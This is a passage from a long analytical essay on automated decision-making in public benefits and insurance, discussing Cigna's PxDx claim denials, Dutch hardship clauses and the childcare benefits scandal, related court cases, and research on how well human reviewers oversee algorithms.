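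In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) used by the health insurer Cigna. The software compares each claim with a list of the treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis and flags any mismatch for refusal. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

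At 1.2 seconds a case, the whole two months' work takes 100 hours. At four minutes a case, it would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time. Even four minutes is tight. Cigna's internal dashboards listed that time for deciding a prior authorisation, and medical directors complained that they could not do those cases well so quickly, according to ProPublica reporting republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At 1.2 seconds, automation bias is hardly a factor, because a doctor has no time to form her own view.

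Cigna used PxDx to reduce the cost of refusing claims. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Reviewing each refusal properly would probably have cost more than the refusal saved.

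Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. The software may still have applied its list perfectly. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals unexamined.

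Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. This distinction is fair because an unexpected bill can seriously harm someone without savings, but usually does less harm than losing a treatment would.

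Patients sued in 2023. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing. In the same report, the patients' lawyers argue that the sign-off was superficial and that California law requires a licensed doctor, not a computer, to judge medical necessity.

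At the end of March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support it (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He let some of them continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether Cigna used a lawful procedure, and many of the refusals may have been correct under the patients' plans. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026. Their *Joint Stipulation* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026) proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status by 29 October, and the court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

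### Triage and reserve staff

Triage means taking the most urgent cases first. If a fifth of the 27 cases an hour are critical and go to the front of the queue, their average wait in the model falls from 13 minutes to under two, while the average for the others rises to 16. In the surge, 12 of the 60 cases an hour would be critical, well within the office's capacity, so critical cases would still hardly wait. Triage fails when the cause of the surge makes most cases critical. If 40 of the 60 were critical, those cases alone would exceed the office's capacity.

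If the arbitrators spent two extra minutes on each case judging its urgency, their utilisation would rise from 90% to 99% and the average wait would grow to about three and a half hours. Other staff or software should therefore sort the cases.

Staff should rank cases by how much harm another hour's delay would do, rather than by severity alone. Suppose one tenant faces eviction tomorrow and another, who would suffer more from losing her home, faces it in three weeks. The office should take the first tenant's case now, because the second loses little by waiting a day. The expected benefits of triage come from arithmetic that assumes cases are sorted accurately. Waymo's announcement that it had adopted triage doesn't show that triage worked.

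Unlike rearranging the queue, calling in reserve staff adds capacity. If five trained reserves join the ten arbitrators after the first hour of the surge, the backlog peaks at 45 cases and clears two and a half hours after the surge ends. Without them, it takes 20 hours to clear. Hiring two more permanent arbitrators instead would cut the 20 hours to a little over five and bring the average wait on ordinary days below two minutes, but it would add a fifth to the payroll all year round.

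Using reserves instead of permanent staff saves money only if the reserves can do the work when they arrive. HMRC, for example, judged its employment check too complicated for temporary staff. The event that causes a surge can also prevent staff from handling it. On the day of the power cut, Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 pm because its facilities had lost electricity.

### Automatic holds and caps on decisions

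An agency could suspend refusals automatically whenever the queue passes a limit, such as 30 cases, which would take the ten arbitrators an hour. For the £150-a-week housing benefit discussed earlier, suspending refusals for all 60 cases in the backlog for a day would cost about £1,300, a seventh of the harm from one eviction. Having to pay for its own lack of staff would give the agency a reason to hire more. The rule would also give anyone who wants a delay a reason to add to the queue, so the agency would have to limit repeat requests.

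The liver board's automatic approvals after 21 days show that an organisation can decide in the applicant's favour by default, though nobody has compared the results with what would have happened otherwise. Waymo's outage is evidence that a default can also do harm, because the holds added to the congestion.

A cap works earlier, by limiting how many harmful decisions the software can issue before the staff catch up. If a share *q* of refusals leads to an urgent case, and the office wants to keep utilisation at or below *ρ*<sub>max</sub>, it can issue at most

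*N* = *ρ*<sub>max</sub> × *cμ* / *q*

refusals an hour. With the ten arbitrators, a utilisation limit of 80% and *q* at 2%, that is 0.8 × 30 / 0.02 = 1,200. An agency with 50,000 refusals to issue after a rule change would have to spread them over about 42 hours instead of sending them all overnight. The price is that correct refusals also take effect later, and the agency keeps paying ineligible people in the meantime. If refusals that prevent fraud or physical danger are among them, the agency would need to exempt those.

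Cigna's history offers some indirect support. When each refusal required costly review, the company paid many cheap claims that it might otherwise have refused, so the cost of doctors' time acted as a cap on refusals. A cap could also raise premiums, because an insurer that pays for more unnecessary tests has to recover the money. Dr Alan Muney, who led the creation of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and add administrative expense to medicine.

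Regulators have begun to consider capacity. California's new rules let the Department of Motor Vehicles restrict the size of a driverless fleet when public safety requires it, CDLLife reports. SFMTA wants the state to also require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Limiting a fleet's size comes close to capping the number of automated decisions, but the department does not have to base the limit on the number of remote workers.

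Any cap depends on accurate values for *μ* and *q*. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each case reviews 3,000 an hour, and a cap based on that speed would limit almost nothing. An agency could also lower the measured *q* by making it harder to complain. Whoever sets the cap should therefore fix a minimum time for each review and estimate *q* from a random sample of refusals, rather than from the number of people who get through on the phone.

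## Grounds for departing from a correct result

An arbitrator with the authority to overrule software and enough time to consider a case may still have to refuse someone like the worker robbed on payday. To help her, the arbitrator needs a ground, which is a legal reason to reach a different result from the one the rule prescribes.

Most grounds for departing from a formally correct result are hardship clauses, proportionality review or open discretion. The Netherlands has debated all three since a scandal over childcare benefits, and its parliament was still rewriting the relevant laws in 2026.

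### The test each ground applies

A hardship clause lets an authority set aside a result that the law makes mandatory. *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior minister, compares it to a general emergency button. The official has to judge whether the prescribed result would be an *onbillijkheid van overwegende aard*, roughly an overriding unfairness, given the scheme's purpose. The clause puts few limits on which conditions the official may ignore, but Dutch drafting guidelines reserve it for cases that lawmakers could not quite foresee and would have provided for if they had. This is close to Aristotle's account of equity.

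The robbed worker would have a strong case under this test. The grant exists to feed people, and the threshold is a rough measure of who can feed themselves. The robbery made that measure useless for her. A poor person who earns slightly too much but has had no such loss would have a weaker case, because lawmakers who set a threshold know that some people will fall just above it.

Proportionality review compares what a decision does to the person with what it achieves. Under article 3:4 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, the harm to the person must not be out of proportion to the decision's aims. Since 2022 the country's highest general administrative court has assessed this by asking whether the measure serves its aim, whether a milder one would do, and whether the burden on the person is reasonable. The review works well for decisions about amounts, since a judge can find it reasonable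 to reclaim €1,000 but not €7,000. It is much weaker when an act of parliament leaves the authority no choice, because judges then tend to assume that parliament has already weighed the interests.

A law gives officials open discretion when it provides that an authority "may" do something, or when it uses a word such as "suitable" that they have to interpret. This discretion is not limited to exceptional cases. But officials must weigh each case, so an agency whose software always chooses the same answer can break the law even if each answer would have been defensible.

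"Significant hardship" can qualify a taxpayer for help from the US Taxpayer Advocate, but it does not by itself change what the taxpayer owes.

Laws fairly often combine a fixed rule with a limited exception. In *Maatwerk en bijzondere wetgeving*, Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2020) examined nearly forty Dutch acts on social security and health, first with software that searched for relevant phrases and then by hand. Many of the acts paired mandatory rules with hardship clauses that covered only particular provisions. Ministers could often narrow officials' remaining discretion through secondary regulations. The study covers only the wording of the acts, so it does not measure how often officials depart from the rules.

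### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority reclaimed the entire advance if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents have receipts for only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under this all-or-nothing rule, they would have had to repay the full €10,000 because they could not document €500.

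Software helped the authority choose which families to investigate, but the authority's reading of the law determined the size of the debts. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents and brought down the government in January 2021. It included all three kinds of failure. Some families had done nothing wrong and lost their benefit by mistake, and the selection of families was in part discriminatory. In other cases, the authority had the facts right and the harm came from the rule itself.

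The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years because it read the statute as requiring full recovery and leaving no room to weigh the consequences. It abandoned that reading in October 2019, although parliament had not changed the relevant text. Parents who had paid part of the cost could now keep a corresponding part of the benefit, and the authority could reclaim less than the full amount if full recovery would be disproportionate. The parents in the example had paid €11,500 of the €12,000, or about 96%, so they would keep roughly €9,583 and repay €417.

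Until October 2019, then, a full recovery based on accurate facts was a correct application of a valid rule, but after that it was a misapplication. An arbitrator who wanted to spare a family in 2015 would have had to defy the country's highest administrative court.

Meuwese and Wolswinkel describe a line of Supreme Court cases in which Dutch judges may go beyond reinterpreting a statute and refuse to apply it if strict application would conflict badly enough with principles of good administration. The judges weigh this case by case. Neither route helps in an emergency, because a parent has to litigate first and a caseworker can hardly predict which statute the courts will reinterpret or set aside next.

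### The urgent-reasons clause

Dutch social security acts had long allowed an agency to waive the recovery of an overpaid benefit for "urgent reasons". Don Ceder, a member of parliament who had practised social security law for six years, told the lower house in June 2026 that people who invoked this clause had almost never succeeded. His speech is in Tweede Kamer's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, an uncorrected transcript of the debate.

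Ceder recalled a woman in the municipality of Wijdemeren who was told to repay €7,000 because her mother had been buying her groceries. If the law counted the groceries as income she should have reported, the demand was formally correct, and her case is one of the closest real examples of a correct but harmful decision. However, the transcript does not include the calculation behind the €7,000.

After a 2023 opinion by Advocate General De Bock, the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, held that "urgent reasons" must work as a hardship clause. An agency must now consider whether the consequences of a recovery are proportionate to its purpose. Ceder said that he and members of several other parties had been drafting a bill to achieve the same thing, and that the ruling made it unnecessary. The clause had done little to protect anyone while the courts read it narrowly,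 so a hardship provision listed in the earlier table of legal rights may offer little protection in practice.

A generous test also has no effect if nobody applies it. Ceder pointed out that computers handle most recoveries routinely, and he worried that the clause would go unused again if claimants had to invoke it themselves. He proposed an amendment that would have required an official to check the proportionality of any recovery larger than three months' benefit, whether or not the claimant complained. This is a severity trigger in the sense used earlier. It would have covered a €7,000 recovery from anyone receiving less than about €2,300 a month, but not a €500 recovery from someone with no savings and an eviction notice.

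Ceder withdrew the amendment, according to the list of votes (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Its explanatory note accepts that checking every recovery would overload the agencies, but argues that most recoveries are small and that the large ones are worth checking. The house instead adopted the motion *Motie van de leden Ceder en Neijenhuis* (Ceder and Neijenhuis, 2026), which asks the government to monitor how willing agencies are to check risky recoveries on their own initiative. The government has until two years after the law takes effect to do so. Monitoring may reveal that an agency never checks, but it does not require any official to review a particular case.

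### How automated agencies handled hardship

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2006), in *Digitale beschikkingsverlening en individuele rechtvaardigheid*, studied what happens to a hardship clause once software makes nearly all the ordinary decisions. They examined three Dutch schemes: rent subsidy (about a million decisions a year), child benefit (nearly two million recipients) and student finance. They interviewed staff and read policy documents and five child benefit files. They then scored each agency against eight requirements. Seven came from the General Administrative Law Act, and they added the eighth, that a human must assess the request.

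| Requirement | Rent subsidy | Child benefit | Student finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful preparation | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Timely decision | Partly | Met | Not met |
| Legal basis and weighing stated | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Proper notification | Met | Partly | Met |
| Power used only for its purpose | Met | Met | Met |
| Proportionate weighing of interests | Met | Met | Met |
| Sound reasons for the individual case | Not met | Not met | Partly |
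| Assessment by a human | Met | Met | Met |

No agency was both careful and quick. Student finance was the most thorough. Its software counted parents' income when calculating a supplementary grant, which is unfair to a student whose parents refuse to contribute after an irreconcilable conflict. Staff could leave that income out, and could also waive a missing document when nobody could reasonably supply it. In one case, a student had had no contact with her father since she was two and could not describe a conflict she knew nothing about. The original calculations applied a valid rule correctly but caused harm, and staff corrected some of them. But a ruling took between six months and two years, by which time a student without money could have dropped out.

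The other two agencies answered faster and investigated less. Rent subsidy staff worked from detailed instructions that listed every known type of exception, and passed anything else to a specialist. Such a list makes treatment more equal, but it is itself a set of rules, so a clerk who only consults it will miss the same unforeseen facts as the software. Child benefit staff told the researchers that they had hardly any time at first to consider special circumstances, and none of the agency's five files mentioned an exception before the claimant objected.

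Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer concluded that hardship clauses were a reasonably adequate remedy, but warned that pressure for efficiency could undermine them. This conclusion seems a little generous, because two of the three agencies failed on careful preparation. The evidence is also thin, as it comes from about ten interviews, mostly with the agencies' own staff and none with claimants. The finding that all three agencies weighed interests proportionately is limited to what the researchers could judge from this material.

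Later research is less encouraging. *Regels en Ruimte* (Kerstens, 2019), a study commissioned by the heads of two Dutch ministries, examined five schemes at five national agencies and found few hardship clauses. A lack of legal freedom was a serious obstacle in debt collection, but not the main obstacle across all the schemes. Many of the agencies tailored decisions mostly after an objection or appeal, so exceptions went to people with the skill and stamina to deal with bureaucracy.

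### The tailored-solution teams

Two of those agencies set up teams to find such cases earlier. UWV pays unemployment and disability benefits, and SVB pays state pensions and child benefit. According to UWV Magazine's *Maatwerkplaatsen* (2021), UWV's national team began work in November 2020. Staff can refer claimants in trouble, and a core group of nine meets weekly to discuss the referrals. One member takes charge of each case and brings together the people involved to examine it from legal, economic and social angles.

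The team handled about forty cases in its first few months. In the one the magazine describes, a man faced a €14,000 fine for failing to report earnings. He insisted that he had reported them, and it soon turned out that he had, but his report had not reached the right person. UWV cancelled the fine. No hardship clause was necessary because the fine was a mistake, and the man only needed somebody to look for his report.

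SVB had nine such teams by then. Its staff noticed that about 1,600 people who were entitled to a state pension had never applied, and telephoned them. Some had found the form too difficult, some had no computer and others did not think they qualified. After the calls, 1,100 (69%) received a pension. They also needed no exception, because the ordinary rule already entitled them to one.

Both stories show that a person with time and a telephone can correct a great deal, but they give little idea of what the teams can do when the rule does exclude somebody. They are also the agencies' own accounts, with no figures for how many requests the teams turned down, how long claimants waited, or what happened to similar people whom nobody referred. A policy adviser at the social affairs ministry who supports the teams told the magazine that they do not solve the underlying problem, such as a law that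 is hard to carry out.

Forty cases is also a tiny number for an agency of UWV's size. The team depends on referrals by colleagues, so it will see more cases as it becomes better known, as one of its members expected. Until then, a claimant's chances depend heavily on whether the employee who answers the phone has heard of the team.

### Two Dutch bills

The lower house passed the social security enforcement bill on 2 July 2026. The bill would write the courts' new reading of "urgent reasons" into the benefit laws and give agencies more freedom to issue a warning instead of a fine. In most cases, an agency could no longer reclaim money paid more than five years earlier. The house voted to keep a 20-year limit for fraud cases, which the government had wanted to cut to ten years.

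Under another amendment, the agency should normally impose no penalty if a claimant makes it plausible that a breach was an honest mistake. The bill had previously left it largely to the agency to decide whether there had been a mistake. The change would help someone who forgot to report a month's wages avoid a penalty, but it does not affect repayment of the benefit.

According to the legislation tracker BILL's page *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, the bill was before the Senate in late July, and the government will set the starting date by royal decree. 1848.nl's *Opvolging aangenomen moties wetsbehandeling Handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026) records that in September the government wrote to the lower house about how it would carry out the motions members had adopted with the bill. Decisions made before the new provisions take effect will stay under the old law, so the bill won't help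 people who already have debts from those decisions.

The other bill is more ambitious and further from completion. In 2022 the government announced that it would strengthen the General Administrative Law Act, which applies to almost every public authority. The main proposal was a last-resort proportionality test for cases in which an act of parliament dictates the result. The authority or a judge could depart from that result if it were disproportionate given the act's purpose. In principle this would help the robbed worker even if her benefit law had no hardship clause. The plans also included more time to object in some cases and a right to have obvious errors corrected.

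A junior minister had promised parliament an update on the bill in the first quarter of 2026, but officials were still writing it in June, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Verzoek vaste commissie Binnenlandse Zaken om tijdige toezending brief voortgaan wetsvoorstel Awb* (2026). On 23 June the interior minister, Heerma (2026), in *Rechtsstaat en Rechtsorde*, told the lower house that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in phases so that agencies could carry it out. That concern is fair, because every agency would have to be ready to weigh cases that its software now settles without human review. But the delay means that the broadest of the Dutch grounds still does not exist, more than six years after the courts gave up the all-or-nothing rule.

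### When the software leaves the discretion out

A legal ground for departing from a result can be missing from the system that applies the law. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment benefits have to meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. If someone misses one, the system suspends the payment, and someone who does not get back in touch within four weeks can lose it altogether. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over these cancellations, but the software was not updated and kept cancelling payments.

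The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. Each cancellation followed the software's instructions, so a formal check of the output would have found no error. But the cancellations misapplied the law, which required somebody to consider each person's circumstances, so they were not strictly "correct but harmful" decisions. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances.

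A failure to consider an exception is easier to remedy than a harsh rule, because the claimant only has to prove that nobody considered an exception, not that she deserved one. The failure is also easy to overlook, because a one-word change in a statute, from "must" to "may", requires the agency to build a step at which the software stops and waits for a person.

### An exception made by a court

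The English case of *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020) is much closer to a correct but harmful decision. Software recalculates Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, every month using the wages received in that month. The case concerned four single mothers who were paid at the end of the month. When their payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the wages arrived a little early, and the software counted two salaries in one month and none in the next.

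The effect goes beyond timing. At 2020–21 rates, a parent with help towards housing costs could earn £292 a month before her benefit began to shrink, and then lost 63p of it for every further pound she earned. Suppose she earns £1,000 a month and her award before deductions is £1,200.

| | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One salary in each month | £754 | £754 | £1,508 |
| Two salaries, then none | £124 | £1,200 | £1,324 |

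She loses £184 (63% of £292) because she can use only one month's allowance against two salaries. She also has to get through a month on £124 of benefit, and she may not know that she needs to save the extra salary.

The High Court had found that the department was misreading its own regulations. The Court of Appeal held that the department had applied them correctly, but still ruled for the mothers because it was irrational for the minister not to have made an exception for this group. The department had argued that a simple, automated benefit needs clear lines. The judges accepted that in general but saw no good reason to leave this problem unsolved, since it was easy to define and bore no relation to what the women earned.

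Irrationality is a very demanding test, and the judges stressed how unusual the case was. The mothers' challenge succeeded partly because they belonged to a group that a programmer could describe in a sentence. The robbed worker could not win this way, because no minister could reasonably be expected to foresee her payday. In November 2020 the government changed the regulations so that officials could move a salary into a different month. Even for the mothers, relief came about two years after they first went to court.

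### Individual justice and the right to be an exception

The legal tests are based on the premise that a rule can be good in general and still wrong for a particular person. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a human needs to decide such cases.

Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, defends an ideal of individual justice, under which a decision-maker assesses each case on its own merits. He argues that an algorithm cannot do this because it always treats a person as an instance of a type that its designers or training data have already defined. A human decision-maker can recognise that an unfamiliar fact matters and decide how much weight it deserves, which is what the funeral applicant needs. Binns also acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, so his argument supports keeping human judgement available but does not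 establish that it should always prevail.

One difficulty is that officials generalise too. A caseworker may believe the funeral applicant because she resembles other honest applicants he has met. But unlike the software, he can ask her a question nobody programmed and change his mind when she produces the undertaker's invoice.

In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan (2022) argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a particular person merely because it is accurate on average. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker must take enough care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception, and must take more care when the possible harm is greater. They propose considering how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is for her, and how badly a wrong decision would hurt her.

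SASSA's bank check does poorly on all of these. It uses a single total and gives no indication of uncertainty, and a refusal can leave someone hungry. On Cen and Raghavan's account, the agency would have to find out more before refusing, without waiting for the applicant to complain. This moves the work from the claimant to the agency, as Ceder's amendment would have done. For a decision with trivial effects, a quick look or none would be enough. But a more individual decision usually needs more personal information, and not everyone wants an agency to ask what each deposit was for.

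Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right to a human decision. He examines several justifications, including accuracy, the chance to take part in the decision, and the need for individual reasons, and finds that none of them supports such a right. Human decisions are often opaque and biased too. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce.

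In the statistical sense, a score is calibrated if

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *s*(*x*) = *p*) = *p*,

where *Y* = 1 means that the predicted outcome is true and *s*(*x*) is the probability that the software assigns to it. Huq has a broader standard in mind, which also covers matters such as discrimination, but the narrow sense is enough to show where the two sides part. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have R2,000 in deposits, and 950 of them can feed themselves. Software that gives every one of them a 95% chance of being able to do so is perfectly calibrated. If it refuses them all, 50 people go hungry.

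Suppose officials review all 1,000. They find 40 of the 50 but are also taken in by 60 people who do not need the grant. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 70, which is Huq's point. But the errors are of different kinds, and leaving aside the cost of the officials' time, the review is worthwhile if wrongly refusing a hungry person is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly paying somebody R370 (60 / 40). Most people would surely accept that ratio. If the officials instead found five of the 50 and were taken in by 200 others, the ratio would be 40, which would be harder to accept. Only evidence about real reviewers can settle which case is closer to the truth.

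Huq is also writing mainly about software that makes predictions, and the Wijdemeren recovery did not depend on a prediction. His proposal is less useful where a fixed rule prescribes the result, since the rule may leave nothing to calibrate.

### Objections to making exceptions

Exceptions tend to go to people who are good at asking for them. This objection, which Kerstens's findings support, is the hardest to answer because the claimants most in need of mercy are often ill, in debt or afraid of official letters. One rejected amendment to the enforcement bill would have allowed recovery only if a claimant could reasonably have known and understood that the payment was too high. According to its explanatory note, an estimated three million people in the Netherlands struggle with reading, writing or arithmetic.

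Abolishing exceptions would not help these people, and it would make the articulate suffer as well. A check that starts without a request does help, like the one in Ceder's amendment or SVB's phone calls. Ministerie van BZK notes that an agency can generally apply a hardship clause on its own initiative, but only if it knows about the circumstances, which highly digitised procedures make difficult. A trigger based on the size of a debt avoids part of the problem, because the agency always knows how much it is reclaiming.

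A second complaint is that making exceptions means treating like cases differently. Ceder himself said that the outcome should not depend on which counter a person visits. The lower house required the government to publish figures every two years on whether agencies treat equal cases equally. It also adopted a motion calling for national guidelines to prevent arbitrary differences between municipalities. The interior ministry has suggested that officials keep a register of tailored decisions and consult colleagues.

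A register should help a good deal, since officials can look up what happened to the last person in the same position. The two-yearly figures will be harder to interpret, because two recoveries may look identical in an agency's data even though one of the families is about to lose its home. If officials treated those families differently, that would be evidence that the clause is working. Refusing all exceptions does not produce equal treatment either, since under the all-or-nothing rule, parents who were missing one receipt owed the same amount as parents who had paid nothing.

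The third objection, which the ministry takes most seriously, is that a hardship clause gives lawmakers an excuse for a bad rule. Members of parliament who cannot agree on a difficult point, or have not investigated how a scheme will work, can add a clause and leave the agencies to resolve the problem. The Council of State, the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman made a similar argument in a joint paper, comparing the tailoring of decisions under a defective law to mopping the floor with the tap running. Exceptions may also satisfy the people who complain loudest, so that nobody presses for a better law.

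The Dutch all-or-nothing rule survived for years without a workable exception, so preventing officials from making exceptions does not force lawmakers to change a rule. In student finance, by contrast, so many hardship requests concerned parents who refused to contribute that lawmakers wrote the exception into the statute. The ministry wants agencies to do this routinely, solving the individual's problem first and then looking for others in the same position. This depends on officials telling lawmakers about recurring problems, and Kerstens found that this communication often worked badly. An annual report to parliament counting the grounds on which officials granted exceptions would at least make it harder for lawmakers to ignore a rule that repeatedly needs the same correction.

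## Whether human reviewers catch the harmful cases

A hardship clause can help the worker robbed on payday only if the official reviewing the decision to refuse her notices that the rule would harm her. Laws that require a human reviewer generally assume that the reviewer will notice such harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.

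### Green's case against human oversight

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared each approach with research on how people use algorithms.

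He argues that restricting fully automated decisions achieves little, because an agency can add a token reviewer. Giving reviewers real discretion does not solve the problem either, because people make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong refusal, or to overlook a dangerous case because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

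Green reports that London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also reports that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

In the judges' cases, the overrides themselves did the harm, and emergency arbitration could do the same. One precaution would be to let the arbitrator depart from the software only in favour of the person affected. That could work for benefit refusals, but not for liver transplants, where helping one patient moves another down the list.

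Policies that require meaningful oversight set conditions much like those in the EU guidelines described earlier. Green argues that officials in high-stakes settings usually already have the authority to overrule software, and that they tend to use that authority badly. He thinks the main conditions are either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to meet.

His 41 documents are policies, not tests of reviewers, so his conclusion depends on the studies he cites. Many of these concern mistaken or biased predictions and may not apply to a benefits office. An official can phone the funeral applicant and ask what the deposits were for, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, similarly distinguish tasks whose answers people could in principle find out, such as diagnosing a fault,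 from predictions of what someone will do. They note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in the first kind of task and algorithm aversion in the second. So the official, who can find out the truth about the deposits, may be more inclined than a judge to accept the software's answer without checking.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The same paper contains the strongest field evidence against Green's conclusion. In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, according to the risk that a child will later be taken into care or that someone will report the family again. Calls with the highest predicted risk of removal carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one without an investigation.

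The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some information about families, so the tool had displayed some wrong scores. For 11,802 reports, the researchers calculated what the scores should have been and compared both the displayed and corrected scores with what the workers did.

| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
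| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even when disagreeing meant going to a supervisor. But they investigated more than half of the calls mistakenly given the mandatory label. Some of those investigations may have been sensible for other reasons, since the score was never meant to be the only consideration.

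The reviewers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, a clear difference appeared only in the top band. Unfortunately, a score that is too high is the closer parallel to a wrongful benefit cut, because the software's error then imposes something on a family that should have been left alone.

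The workers had information that the scoring tool did not. They had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, and they could look up a family's history in the county's records, where it was intact even if the tool had counted it as zero. In the notation used earlier, the records gave them the correct *x*, and the call gave them part of *z*. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records.

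De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred these explanations from the setting and from discussions with the county's staff, and could not test them by withholding the records from some workers. They also suggest that showing only a score, without its reasons, may have helped, because a summary of the inputs might have discouraged workers from looking at the original records. But a summary might also have revealed the fault to a worker who saw a zero where she expected a long history.

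Later visits to the families suggest that the workers had noticed real danger. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers went on to offer services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the other cases. Nobody visited the families whose calls the workers dropped, so the number of children they missed is unknown.

These were mistakes, which correct data would have fixed. The robbed worker's data is already correct.

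### A trial with accurate scores

The Allegheny data covers 2015 to 2017, and the county has since repaired the fault. A more recent paper, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could choose to use a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

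Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Investigations increased for children who were coming to harm and fell for those in better health. The teams were not simply sending more investigators to the children with the highest scores.

Grimon and Mills think that the teams considered how much a visit would help a child as well as how much danger the child was in. For example, a visit might reduce one child's risk of entering care from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 10%. A correct score ranks the first child higher, but a visit would help the second more. The teams' notes suggest that the tool also freed them from searching old files, so they could discuss family structure and recent changes. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

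Of these studies, this one comes closest to a case of a correct but harmful decision. The software worked and its scores were informative, but following them mechanically would probably have left some children worse off. Hospital admissions are also an unusually good measure of success, because they do not depend on whether anyone agreed with the software.

But both groups in the trial had human decision-makers. The experiment therefore shows that the tool helped the social workers, while the claim that they improved on the tool depends on a statistical estimate of what the software would have done alone. Grimon and Mills could not test that claim directly because leaving the decision to software was legally and practically impossible. The score was also only advice, whereas a benefits official who wants to depart from a binding rule needs a legal ground as well as a good reason.

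### Reviewers who receive discriminatory advice

In the hotline study, someone with the right records could see that a score was wrong, but discrimination is harder to see in a single file.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

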